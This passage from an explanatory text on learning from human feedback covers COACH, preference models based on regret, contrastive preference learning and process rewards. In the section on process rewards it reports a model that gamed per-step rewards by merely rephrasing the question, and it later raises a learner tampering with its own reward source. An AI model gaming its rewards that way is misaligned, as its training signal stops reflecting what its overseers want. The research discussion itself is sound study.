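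The buttons used different traces. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so a choice lost half its weight in about 0.45 seconds. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so losing half the weight took nearly four minutes. The trainer could therefore use +4 to reward everything the robot had done in the session.

The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes:

| Behaviour | What the robot learned to do | TAMER |
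|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach a distant ball, back away from a near one | Learned it |
| Hide | Turn away from a distant ball, back away from a near one | Learned it |
| Follow | Go to the ball | Learned it |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder | Failed |
| Cylinder | Go to the cylinder | Failed |

For the last behaviour, the trainer borrowed a method from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow the ball, then using the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally pressing +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER could not learn this way because it cannot reward a long series of actions.

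Robots trained with TAMER also tended to forget what they had learned. In one demonstration, the trainer used many quick rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove off. If TAMER had predicted 5 points for staying and 4.5 for driving, for example, a reward of 1 could have lowered the prediction for staying to 4.2, making driving the higher-rated action. Under COACH, any reward makes the robot more likely to repeat what it did.

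The demonstrations show that COACH can work on a real robot with a noisy camera. They are weak evidence for ranking the two methods, because the only trainer knew how COACH worked and used techniques that suit it. The robot's program also used a variant of the update that changes the preference scores more directly.

### Learning from the screen

COACH's robot relied on hand-designed image features, such as how much of the ball's colour appeared in each part of the picture. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaced these with a neural network that learns from the raw image. They tested the result, Deep COACH, in a square room in the video game Minecraft.

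People give far less feedback than neural networks normally need, so the researchers designed Deep COACH to learn from less. Before training, part of the network learned to compress and reconstruct 10,000 pictures of the room, which gave it a rough representation of the room. Deep COACH also stored each response with up to ten steps leading up to it, and learned from these records repeatedly. Finally, it kept the probabilities of its actions close together, so that a few responses were enough to change which action was most likely. The researchers worried that trainers would otherwise get frustrated and give up.

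Two of the researchers trained the agent to find a gold block or to patrol the edge of the room, which took fewer than 100 responses and 10 to 15 minutes. Deep TAMER found the block just as reliably but stopped frequently on patrol. The original COACH, given the same compressed images, sometimes got stuck repeating an action that further feedback could not change.

The patrol is a good task for a human trainer because simple rewards for being in the right places would not teach it. Arumugam and colleagues remark that a program that earned points at every corner and lost them for crossing the middle would just stay in one corner.

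The trainers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, and almost none near the end of the patrol training. This looks more like the advantage than the persistent rewards in Ho and colleagues' experiments. But both trainers belonged to the team whose paper describes human feedback as fading in this way, so they may have trained accordingly. They also gave mostly punishment at the start, unlike most of the untrained people in other studies. The team left for future work the question of whether newcomers would train Deep COACH as successfully.

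One of the changes in Deep COACH fits awkwardly with the idea that trainers judge an action against the program's current behaviour. Deep COACH always took the action it rated most likely to be right, because trainers found random choices confusing. It might rate turning left only a few percentage points above the alternatives and still turn left every time. A trainer would reasonably think it had learned to turn left and stop praising it.

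The stored feedback can also go out of date. If the trainer praised a detour when it was an improvement, the record still counts as praise after the detour has become a mistake. Deep COACH adjusts old records for how likely the learner now is to take the action, but not for the trainer's higher standard. The researchers saw occasional lapses late in training, which they attributed to forgetting caused by learning from stored feedback. Deep COACH usually recovered by itself.

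These experiments don't show how COACH compares with similar methods. Poole and Lee noted in 2021 that it was unclear how COACH compares with versions of TAMER that include an actor and critic, or that also learn from the task's own rewards.

### When later feedback counts too much

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace Under Reward*, asked what COACH does if the trainer gives other kinds of feedback. They considered three kinds: the task's own reward for each step, a 1 for correct actions and a 0 for incorrect ones, and the advantage.

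COACH has no discount factor. Suppose a learner can go left and receive 4 points and then 10, or go right and receive 10 and then nothing. With a discount factor of γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. If its eligibility trace doesn't fade, COACH credits the first move with all the points that follow. It therefore compares 14 with 10 and goes left, even when γ is 0.5 and going left is worth only 9.

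A trace that fades by half at every step would solve this problem. But γ also discounts states that the learner reaches later, through the weight d(s) in the formula for ∇ρ, and λ can't do this. With γ = 0.9, a choice at step 10 should count for about 35% as much as one at the start, but COACH counts both equally. This does little harm if the learner can adjust its behaviour in each state separately. If the same numbers in θ control behaviour in several states, as in a neural network, COACH may improve a late choice but worsen an early one that matters more.

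Shah and colleagues write in their abstract that COACH can behave sub-optimally under all three kinds of feedback. Their analysis supports this for task rewards and for correct-or-incorrect feedback, but they accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that COACH should converge if the feedback is the advantage. Later feedback does little damage in that case because Fido's advantages, weighted by how often he takes each route, always average zero. The feedback on his later steps therefore adds nothing on average to the credit for an earlier one.

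Their own version, E-COACH (for episodic COACH), discounts feedback by the number of steps since the attempt began:

Δθ = α × γᵗ × f × (the sum of ∇π / π for every choice so far)

The sum is a trace that does not decay and resets with each attempt. Each choice gets credit for all the feedback from then on, with the right discount. On average, this gives the same adjustment as REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. E-COACH therefore improves the expected return if the feedback is the task's own reward. The result is the same if the feedback is the advantage, because the later feedback averages to zero.

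For correct-or-incorrect feedback, Shah and colleagues argue that the target policy earns 1 point at every step, and any mistake means one point fewer. A learner that collects as many points as possible must then follow the target policy. This argument only works if the points never stop, as in a continuing task like Knox and Stone's. In Fido's garden, the day ends when he enters the house, and the direct walk has a return of 3.44 at γ = 0.9. If he walks back and forth between the first two tiles, he gets 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a return of 5.26, so E-COACH could learn to keep him outside.

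The proofs also don't guarantee that E-COACH will find the best possible policy. It can settle at a local optimum or at a *saddle point*, where the return is locally flat even though changing the policy in some direction would improve it. For correct-or-incorrect feedback, the proof assumes that E-COACH is already close to the policy that earns the most feedback.

In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH and Q-learning both learned from all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with task rewards and had some difficulty with the advantage. However, MacGlashan and colleagues' Q-learner had failed when it got a point for each correct step. The two teams may have treated the end of an attempt differently, which would greatly affect these results.

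The length of the trace determines how much harm people's persistent rewards can do. If feedback affects only the latest action, COACH would learn to take Fido into the house even from an owner who never stops rewarding correct steps. If feedback also affects every earlier action in the walk, her extra biscuits add up and COACH would favour a longer walk over a short one, as a reward maximiser does. The TurtleBot's trainer could avoid much of this by using the +4 button only for a complete sequence that had gone well.

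## Progress and regret in preference learning and step-by-step rewards

Fido's owner responds to one action at a time, but people who help train a language model more often see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. People can also train a robot by comparing two short clips of its movements. Learning from such comparisons is a common form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In the usual version, a program called a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the replies or clips people chose, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model or robot to get high scores.

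A comparison between two clips can be as ambiguous as a biscuit given as a reward. If Fido's owner prefers the first clip, she may mean that Fido gained more in it or that he behaved more sensibly.

### Partial return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, turn both readings into formulas. They call a clip a *segment*, meaning a short stretch of states and actions. On the first reading, people compare the *partial return* of the two segments, which is the sum of the rewards within each:

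P(first preferred) = logistic(partial return of first − partial return of second)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

On the second reading, people compare *regret*, which is how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part in the task,

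regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

Here V*(s) is the return from state s if the learner does as well as possible from then on. Lower regret is better, so

P(first preferred) = logistic(regret of second − regret of first)

Suppose every step costs Fido 1 point until he reaches the house, and he starts five steps away:

| Segment | Partial return | V* at the start | V* at the end | Regret |
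|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the house | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

If his owner judges the segments by partial return, she is equally likely to pick either one. If she judges by regret, she picks the first segment 98% of the time.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) gives a similar example in which only reaching the goal earns a reward. Two segments that both stop short of the goal have the same partial return, even if one heads towards it and the other away. Their regret can differ only if delay lowers the return. Without discounting or a penalty for each step, Fido can walk away and still come back for the biscuit without losing any reward, so neither segment has any regret.

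The two readings also differ when luck is involved. Someone who judges by partial return prefers a winning lottery ticket to no ticket, while someone who judges by regret may think that buying the ticket was a mistake even though it won. For such tasks, Knox and colleagues add up V*(s) − Q*(s, a) for each step, which leaves out good and bad luck. (Q*(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a and then does as well as possible.)

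This affects what a program can learn. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points half the time and loses 10 otherwise, while playing safe earns nothing. Gambling is the better choice because it earns half a point on average. If the prize were 9 points, playing safe would be better. Someone who always picks the higher partial return will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whichever the prize is, so a program could never learn from their choices whether it should gamble. Someone who judges by regret prefers gambling to playing safe when the prize is 11, whether the gamble wins or loses, and prefers playing safe to either outcome when the prize is 9.

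### What people preferred in a delivery game

To find out which formula fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Mechanical Turk a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 points, depending on the road surface. Coins add a point and roadblocks take one away. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

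They measured each formula's *loss*, which is lower if the formula gave a higher probability to the choices people made. The last column of the table shows the loss converted back into a typical probability.

| Formula | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicts people's choices better, but neither formula predicts them very well, partly because participants could also answer "same". Neither formula can achieve a loss below 0.69 on those answers.

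Knox and colleagues also looked at pairs in which one segment had earned exactly 1 point less than the other, or exactly 2 points less. People still tended to prefer the segment that had improved the van's position more (correlations of at least 0.3), which shouldn't happen if they cared only about partial return.

The researchers then used each formula to learn a reward function from the preferences, and worked out the best policy for it. The regret formula led to a nearly optimal policy more often when the sets of preferences were small, and both formulas always did when the sets were large. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons just to improve the partial-return formula's results. Without that batch, its policies were worse than driving at random.

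The participants had learned the exact value of every coin and sheep before they compared anything. People who compare real robots or chatbots have no such point values, so they may find regret harder to judge.

What people mean by a comparison also depends on what they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move people towards one reading or the other in the same game. In one experiment, about 40 people in each group compared segments with the partial returns on display, with the regrets on display, or with neither. Both displays moved people's choices towards the number they could see. In another, the researchers changed only the question:

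| Question | Intended reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | Neither | Used for comparison |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small but significant shift |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |

With only nine people per question, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. There may also have been less room for a shift towards regret. In a related experiment, the regret formula already fitted the preferences of people with no special training better than the partial-return formula fitted those of people trained to use partial return.

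Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately collect both kinds of answer. The program could learn from one kind that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from the other that buying a ticket is a bad idea.

### Which future does the person have in mind?

Regret is a graded version of correctness. If the short path is again worth 10 points, the detour 6 and the flowerbeds 0, the detour has a regret of 4 no matter how Fido usually behaves.

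Comparing two routes partly avoids the problem of whether the owner is judging correctness or improvement. The detour is 6 points better than the flowerbeds whether she measures both against the best route or against Fido's present average. She can also prefer the detour today without telling Fido that it is good enough, which is harder to do with a biscuit.

But if the segments stop before Fido reaches the house, the owner has to imagine what he would do next. Suppose one segment leaves him at the gate to the short path and another leaves him halfway along the detour. With perfect behaviour he would earn 9 more points from the gate and 5 from the detour. In practice he earns only 2 from the gate, because he doesn't know the short path yet and usually wanders off there. An owner who judges by regret will prefer the segment that ends at the gate, while one who expects Fido to carry on as he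 does now will prefer the one that ends on the detour.

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) argue that it is more realistic to assume people judge a segment by the policy they are watching than by the best policy, since they often don't know the best policy and so can't tell how far a segment falls short of it. Their formula adds the rewards in the segment to the person's rough estimate of what the watched policy would earn afterwards. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) had proposed a more general version, called *bootstrapped return*, which adds the segment's rewards to whatever value the person attaches to the state where it ends.

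Assmus and colleagues built an algorithm, SP3O, on their formula. It did better than three other methods in most of their tests with simulated robots and a language model, especially in long tasks. They also found that segments should be neither very short nor very long. These results show how well the algorithm learns. To find out which future people have in mind, researchers would need comparisons where the formulas disagree, like the one at the gate.

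### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most RLHF programs still assume that people compare partial returns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows why these programs often work even if people judge by regret, a mismatch that we might expect to make them learn the wrong thing.

Such a program assigns a number to every possible step and adjusts these numbers until the segments that people prefer tend to have higher totals. It treats the numbers as rewards. But if people judge by regret, the numbers that best explain their choices are the *optimal advantages*:

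A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This is the advantage from the previous section, except that it compares an action with the best policy instead of the learner's current one. If the action leads from s to s′ and earns a reward of r, then Q*(s, a) = r + γV*(s′), so

A*(s, a) = r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the original reward plus a potential-based shaping term, with V* as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such a term doesn't change which policies are best. A program that wrongly treats these numbers as rewards and maximises them will therefore still end up with the right behaviour.

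In the example where Fido loses 1 point per step, a step towards the house has an optimal advantage of 0 and a step away has one of −2. The best step always scores 0 and all others score less, so Fido can't gain anything by going round in circles. He also doesn't need to look ahead, because the optimal advantage of each step already includes its consequences. In simulations, Q-learning learned faster from optimal advantages than from the task's own rewards.

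The trouble is that the program learns only an approximation. If it compares segments of equal length and doesn't discount, it can add the same amount to every step without changing which segment has the higher total. People's choices therefore can't tell it how high the numbers should be overall. Suppose it happens to learn numbers that are 1.5 points too high:

| Step | Correct number | Learned number |
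|---|---|---|
| Towards the house | 0 | +1.5 |
| Away from the house | −2 | −0.5 |

One step forward and one back now earn 1 point in total, so a program that maximises reward will walk back and forth forever. If the rewards are too low, every loop loses points and the program will finish as soon as it can. This does no harm when the task is to reach the house, but it would ruin a task that is supposed to continue, such as patrolling a garden.

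A program that takes the step with the highest number has neither problem. Knox and colleagues compared it with a reward maximiser in 1,080 simulated training runs on small grids, using preferences generated from regret. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which program would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total, and whether the task was supposed to end.

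Knox and colleagues also found a way to make the reward maximiser safer. They let some segments in the training data continue after the task has ended, with each extra step counting as 0. If Fido enters the house on the first step of a three-step segment, for example, the other two steps count as 0. Because those steps stay at 0, the program can no longer raise all its other numbers without affecting the comparisons. In the simulations, this brought the number for the best step in each state closer to 0, but not all the way, so they warn against relying on the partial-return formula even with this correction.

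### Two replies to one request

When people compare two replies from a language model, each segment is usually a single action, the whole reply. The developers of ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 learned a reward function from such comparisons and then trained the model to maximise the reward for its next reply. In effect, they set γ to 0, although a conversation can continue for many turns.

Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the numbers are rewards. Suppose a user asks for help with a letter without saying who it is for. Asking about the recipient is of no immediate use but will probably lead to a better letter. A model that maximizes only immediate reward should therefore guess the recipient and start writing.

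If people judge by regret, the problem disappears. They prefer the question because they can see where it leads, so it gets a higher score than the guess. The model can give the reply with the highest score, and γ makes no difference. The developers' code stays the same, and only the meaning of the score changes.

What the scores mean would start to matter if developers used them to plan over a whole conversation. If a helpful question scores well above 0, adding up the scores rewards a model for asking more questions and putting off the letter, much as Fido puts off going into the house.

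Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models still concerns single replies, where the difference between the two formulas mostly disappears. But some people treat even a choice between two outputs as a chance to teach. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

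### Learning a policy without a reward

If people's comparisons already show which actions are best, a program may not need a reward function. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), which Hejna and colleagues derive from the regret formula, learns a policy directly from the comparisons.

It uses a result from *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which the learner earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In this setting, the best policy π* and the optimal advantage contain the same information:

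A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a | s)

The number α sets the size of the bonus. Hejna and colleagues put the right-hand side into the regret formula in place of the advantage. The probability that a person prefers the first segment then depends only on how likely the policy is to take the actions in each segment:

P(first preferred) = logistic(α × [sum of γᵗ ln π for first − sum of γᵗ ln π for second])

Suppose Fido's policy is to step towards the house 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time, and α and γ are both 1. The formula gives a probability of 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%, that his owner prefers two steps towards the house to two steps away. If she prefers them more often than that, CPL makes him more likely to step towards the house. If he steps towards it 90% of the time, the formula gives 98.8%.

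CPL can't raise all its numbers at once, because the probabilities of Fido's actions have to add up to 1. Fido also has no rewards to collect by going round in circles. With few comparisons, though, CPL may give a high probability to actions that nobody has judged, so Hejna and colleagues added a correction that favours actions in the data.

The researchers first tested CPL on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. When each segment appeared in one comparison, CPL did better on five of the six tasks than P-IQL, which learns a reward function first. When learning from images, the two methods did about equally well with this amount of data, but CPL took 10 hours and P-IQL took 16.5. The researchers had generated the preferences from regret, so these tests can't show whether CPL works with real people's preferences.

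They also used 100 or 500 real preferences about simulated robots that walk or hop. The third method in the table, Preference Transformer, learns a reward that can depend on earlier steps. Higher scores are better.

| Robot and data | Preferences | CPL | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 100 | 109 | 100 | 110 |
| Walker, replay | 500 | 48 | 72 | 77 |
| Hopper, expert | 100 | 109 | 89 | 87 |
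| Hopper, replay | 500 | 72 | 60 | 79 |

CPL beat P-IQL in three of the four cases and did much worse in the fourth. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences in that case didn't follow regret, since they came from one person who applied rules decided in advance. This is plausible, but it also means CPL depends on people judging by regret.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons of language-model replies without a separate reward model, is a special case of CPL in which each segment is one action and both segments in a comparison start from the same state. More recent work also builds on CPL; for instance, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses its regret formula. Even so, Assmus and colleagues describe many current methods, including RLHF for language models, as training a reward model first.

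### Rewards for steps of reasoning

A language model that solves a maths problem writes a series of steps before its answer. The simplest reward depends only on whether the answer is right. This reward gives little information about which steps helped, so researchers have also tried *process rewards*, which score each step.

One way to get such scores is to have people mark steps as correct or incorrect, as Lightman and colleagues did in 2023. This is expensive. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, also argue that it measures the wrong thing, because a correct step may not bring the model any closer to the answer. They define the progress of a step as

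progress = chance of a right answer after the step − chance before it

The researchers estimate these chances by having a program complete the solution many times from each point and counting how often it gets the right answer. If it succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts before a step and 55 of 100 after it, the step gets a progress score of 0.25. Setlur and colleagues then train another model to predict these scores for new steps.

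Earlier automated methods rewarded the chance of success itself, which mixes up how good a step is with how promising the solution already was. Suppose a program is working on two solutions and has room to keep only one:

| Solution | Chance before the step | Chance after it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.20 |

If the program chooses between solutions by their chance of success alone, it keeps the first solution and credits a step that made success less likely. Setlur and colleagues combine the chance of success with how much each step changes it, so that the program also explores less promising solutions that are improving.

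In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model after each step based on the chance that a much stronger program would succeed from there. The model learned to only rephrase the question. Each rephrasing earned a high reward because the stronger program could still solve the problem. This is the same mistake as giving Fido a biscuit for every moment he spends near the house. The model would have earned nothing for rephrasing if it had been rewarded for progress.

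### Who should finish the solution?

The amount of progress depends on which program completes the solutions. Setlur and colleagues call this program the *prover*. Using the model in training, the obvious choice, adds no new information because a standard algorithm already computes how each step changes that model's own chance of success.

A very weak prover is no use either, because it fails whatever the step was. A very strong one succeeds whatever the step was. To get a prover of intermediate strength, the researchers let a program try K times and counted a success if any attempt was right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For a step that raises p from 10% to 30%, this gives:

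| Attempts | Chance before the step | Chance after it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The value of this step is clearest with four attempts. Four attempts also worked best in Setlur and colleagues' experiments, in which programs used the scores to search for solutions. The prover may even be weaker than the model it helps to train, as long as its scores distinguish that model's good steps from its bad ones and don't differ too much from the model's own on which steps are good.

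The researchers tested their method on Gemma 2 models, now well out of date, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning with the two smaller models, adding progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% compared with rewarding only the final answer, and the 2-billion-parameter model reached the same accuracy about six times as fast. Earlier automated process rewards had improved results by only 1 or 2%.

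The scores along a complete solution add up to its final result minus the chance of success at the start, because the intermediate terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. A model therefore can't increase its total by making a mistake and correcting it. But Setlur and colleagues' training method credits each step with its own progress and the model's chance of eventually getting the right answer, rather than with this total, so the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. This is one reason the prover has to agree reasonably well with the model about which steps are good.

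### Measured progress and human judgement

These progress scores resemble what a dog trainer does when she praises an improvement, but nobody has judged the steps. A computer checks the final answers and counts successes. The success of the method therefore tells us that progress can be a useful training signal, and nothing about whether people reward progress. A person and a prover can easily disagree:

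| Step | Person who marks correctness | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the question accurately | Correct | About 0 |
| Does a valid calculation that leads to a dead end | Correct | Negative |
| Makes a wrong guess that suggests the right method | Incorrect | Positive |

Setlur and colleagues judge a step by comparing the prover's chances of success before and after it, rather than by comparing the step with the learner's usual behaviour or the best possible behaviour. The same step can therefore count as progress with one prover and make no difference with another.

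Counting successes also requires a way to check the answer, which is easy for a sum but harder for a robot tidying a room. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) instead uses a language model to rate the work. The method uses the probability the model gives to each possible rating, rather than only the rating it would print. If the model gives a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the result could be 4.4, which is precise enough to register small changes. These ratings can estimate progress on a task, and using them as frequent feedback helped programs learn from fewer attempts in robotics and maths.

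Such a rating is a judgement, like a person's, and the model that gives it can be wrong.

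## What happens when a learner reads its rewards wrongly

A sound judgement can still mislead a learner that misunderstands it. For example, Fido gets a biscuit because taking the detour was an improvement, but he concludes that his owner likes the detour best.

A learner can also be wrong about where a reward came from, for instance if Fido works out how to open the biscuit tin. Would a learner that treats biscuits as evidence leave the tin alone? This question also matters for powerful AI systems.

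### What the owner could have done instead

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a general way to work out a person's goal from what she does. The learner treats her behaviour as a choice from a set of options. It matches each option with something the learner itself could do, and assumes that she tends to choose options whose matches suit her goal:

P(option) ∝ e^(β × value of the matching behaviour)

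If β is 0, she chooses at random. If it is very high, she nearly always picks the best option.

Suppose a person switches off a robot. She could have let it carry on, so the robot compares what it was about to do with standing still for the rest of the time. It concludes that she would rather have it stand still. Other kinds of feedback work in the same way:

| What the person does | What she could have done | What the learner concludes |
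|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two clips | Picked the other | The first behaviour is better |
| Demonstrates a route | Taken any other route | Few routes are much better than hers |
| Switches the robot off | Left it on | Standing still is better than what it was about to do |
| Gives a reward | Given a punishment | The learner did better than she expected |

The last row assumes that people judge a learner against their expectations. A reward then matches what the learner did, and a punishment matches what the person had expected:

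P(reward) = logistic(β × [value of what it did − value of what she expected])

This is feedback on improvement, with the owner's expectation as the standard. To interpret it, Fido has to know what she expected. Suppose he knows that one of the two permitted routes is worth 10 to her, the other 6 and the flowerbeds 0, but he has no idea which route she prefers. He takes the detour and gets a biscuit. With β = 0.5, his conclusion depends heavily on what he thinks she expected:

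| What Fido thinks she expected | Chance of a biscuit if she prefers the detour | Chance if she prefers the short path | His belief that she prefers the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flowerbeds | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| The short path | 88% | 12% | 88% |

If she expected him to go through the flowerbeds, he learns almost nothing from the biscuit about which route she prefers. But if he wrongly thinks she expected him to take the short path, a single biscuit nearly convinces him that she wants the detour.

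Learners rarely observe a person's expectations or the options she considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### Is she teaching or just walking?

A learner may also be wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it anything. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this problem with demonstrations. Suppose a robot knows that it may use the pavement, and watches a person to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. She takes the pavement. If she is just going somewhere, she might have done so even if grass were allowed, since she uses both equally often when both are allowed. If she is teaching, she would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it was.

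Suppose the robot starts out 50% confident that it must keep off the grass. A *literal* robot, which assumes that she is just walking, becomes 67% confident. A *pedagogic* robot, which assumes that she is teaching, becomes certain. The pedagogic robot learns more than the literal one if she is teaching, but its certainty is unjustified if she isn't.

We might expect the safer assumption to depend on the task. But Milli and Dragan prove that in any task where person and robot want the same result, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

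1. Pedagogic robot, person who teaches
2. Literal robot, person who teaches
3. Literal robot, person who doesn't teach
4. Pedagogic robot, person who doesn't teach

The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot responds as well as possible to a person who teaches, so the first combination is at least as good as the second. A person who teaches picks actions that help a literal robot, so the second is at least as good as the third. The literal robot responds as well as possible to a person who doesn't teach, so the third is at least as good as the fourth. A literal robot therefore benefits from teaching even though it doesn't expect it, but a pedagogic robot may mistake ordinary actions for teaching.

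Milli and Dragan then used data from an experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 online workers walked through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own walk. Those who also earned points for what another person learned from watching them were more likely to visit several safe colours or walk in loops on safe tiles.

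As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot had no detectable advantage. The literal robot guessed their rewards correctly slightly more often, though the difference was not significant.

Part of the reason may be that people teach in different ways. Only 70% of those in the teaching group fitted the researchers' model of a teacher better than their model of someone just walking. When simulated teachers followed the teacher model only 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

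*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reports that a robot achieves more for a person when it interprets her behaviour as teaching. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan, because Malik and colleagues calculated strategies for the person and the robot that fit together, which is the first combination in the ranking.

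The ranking doesn't mean that Fido should just collect biscuits, because the literal robot also infers a goal from what the person does. It just doesn't assume that she chose her actions to teach it. An owner who gives biscuits is obviously trying to teach something, so the distinction is a little different for rewards. A literal Fido would assume that she comments on each step as it comes, while a pedagogic Fido would assume that she also chose when to comment, and how warmly, by thinking about what he would conclude. If she was silent because she was looking at her phone, the pedagogic Fido may wrongly conclude that she meant something by it.

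### Estimating how a person teaches

A robot could avoid choosing between these assumptions by estimating how much each person teaches. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which people mix teaching with ordinary walking. It predicted people's steps much better, but the robot that used it was no better at guessing the rewards.

This is possible because predicting what people do and inferring why they do it are different problems. Milli and Dragan give an example in which one of two goals is twice as common in the data as the other, but the robot assumes that both are equally common. A model that perfectly describes how people behave under each goal is then worse at identifying their goals than a model whose error happens to cancel out the robot's mistaken assumption.

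Estimating a trainer's habits did help I-SABL in the rat game, but that was probably an easier problem, because I-SABL only had to estimate how often a trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions. It could also compare many responses from the same trainer.

Milli and Dragan suggest making it easier for people to teach, perhaps by building simpler robots. Designers can also change what they ask people to do. In the delivery game, for example, showing people the regret or partial return of each segment changed how they compared segments. Jeon and colleagues let the learner request whichever kind of feedback it predicted would be most informative. In their simulations, demonstrations were best at first, when the learner had little information about the goal, and comparisons were better later.

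### Experts make the same mistakes

Teaching people how reinforcement learning works may not be enough to help them choose the right rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that even people who know how it works often choose the wrong ones. They asked 30 people who had used reinforcement learning in research or studied it in depth to write rewards for a program that has to keep itself fed.

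The program moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have been enough.

When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 participants' reward functions made the right behaviour the best one. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did.

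Most participants (83%) had chosen at least some of their numbers by considering how good each situation was. One of them gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

With these rewards, the program earns the most by standing at the water and drinking forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away. If the program reaches it without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps and then walks back thirsty, it earns roughly 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 points in 28 steps. Staying at the water for those 28 steps would have earned it 8.4 points.

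Only about 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues point out that Knox and Stone had found the same short-sightedness in people without training. The result also makes it more plausible that some of the loops in Fido's garden were mistakes. About half of these participants got the incentives wrong, even though they knew that the program would maximise reward and that the ten best would earn a bonus.

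People can partly make up for this by testing a program and adjusting its rewards. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts said they had found their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight self-driving projects whose researchers described their methods for the paper. But rewards that work with one learner may fail with another. In simulations by Booth and colleagues, one set of rewards worked well with γ = 0.8 and very badly with γ = 0.99. Twenty-two participants had tried several versions of their rewards and chosen one that worked at least in the easiest layout. Of these, 15 had rejected a version that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm.

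### A written reward function is also a clue

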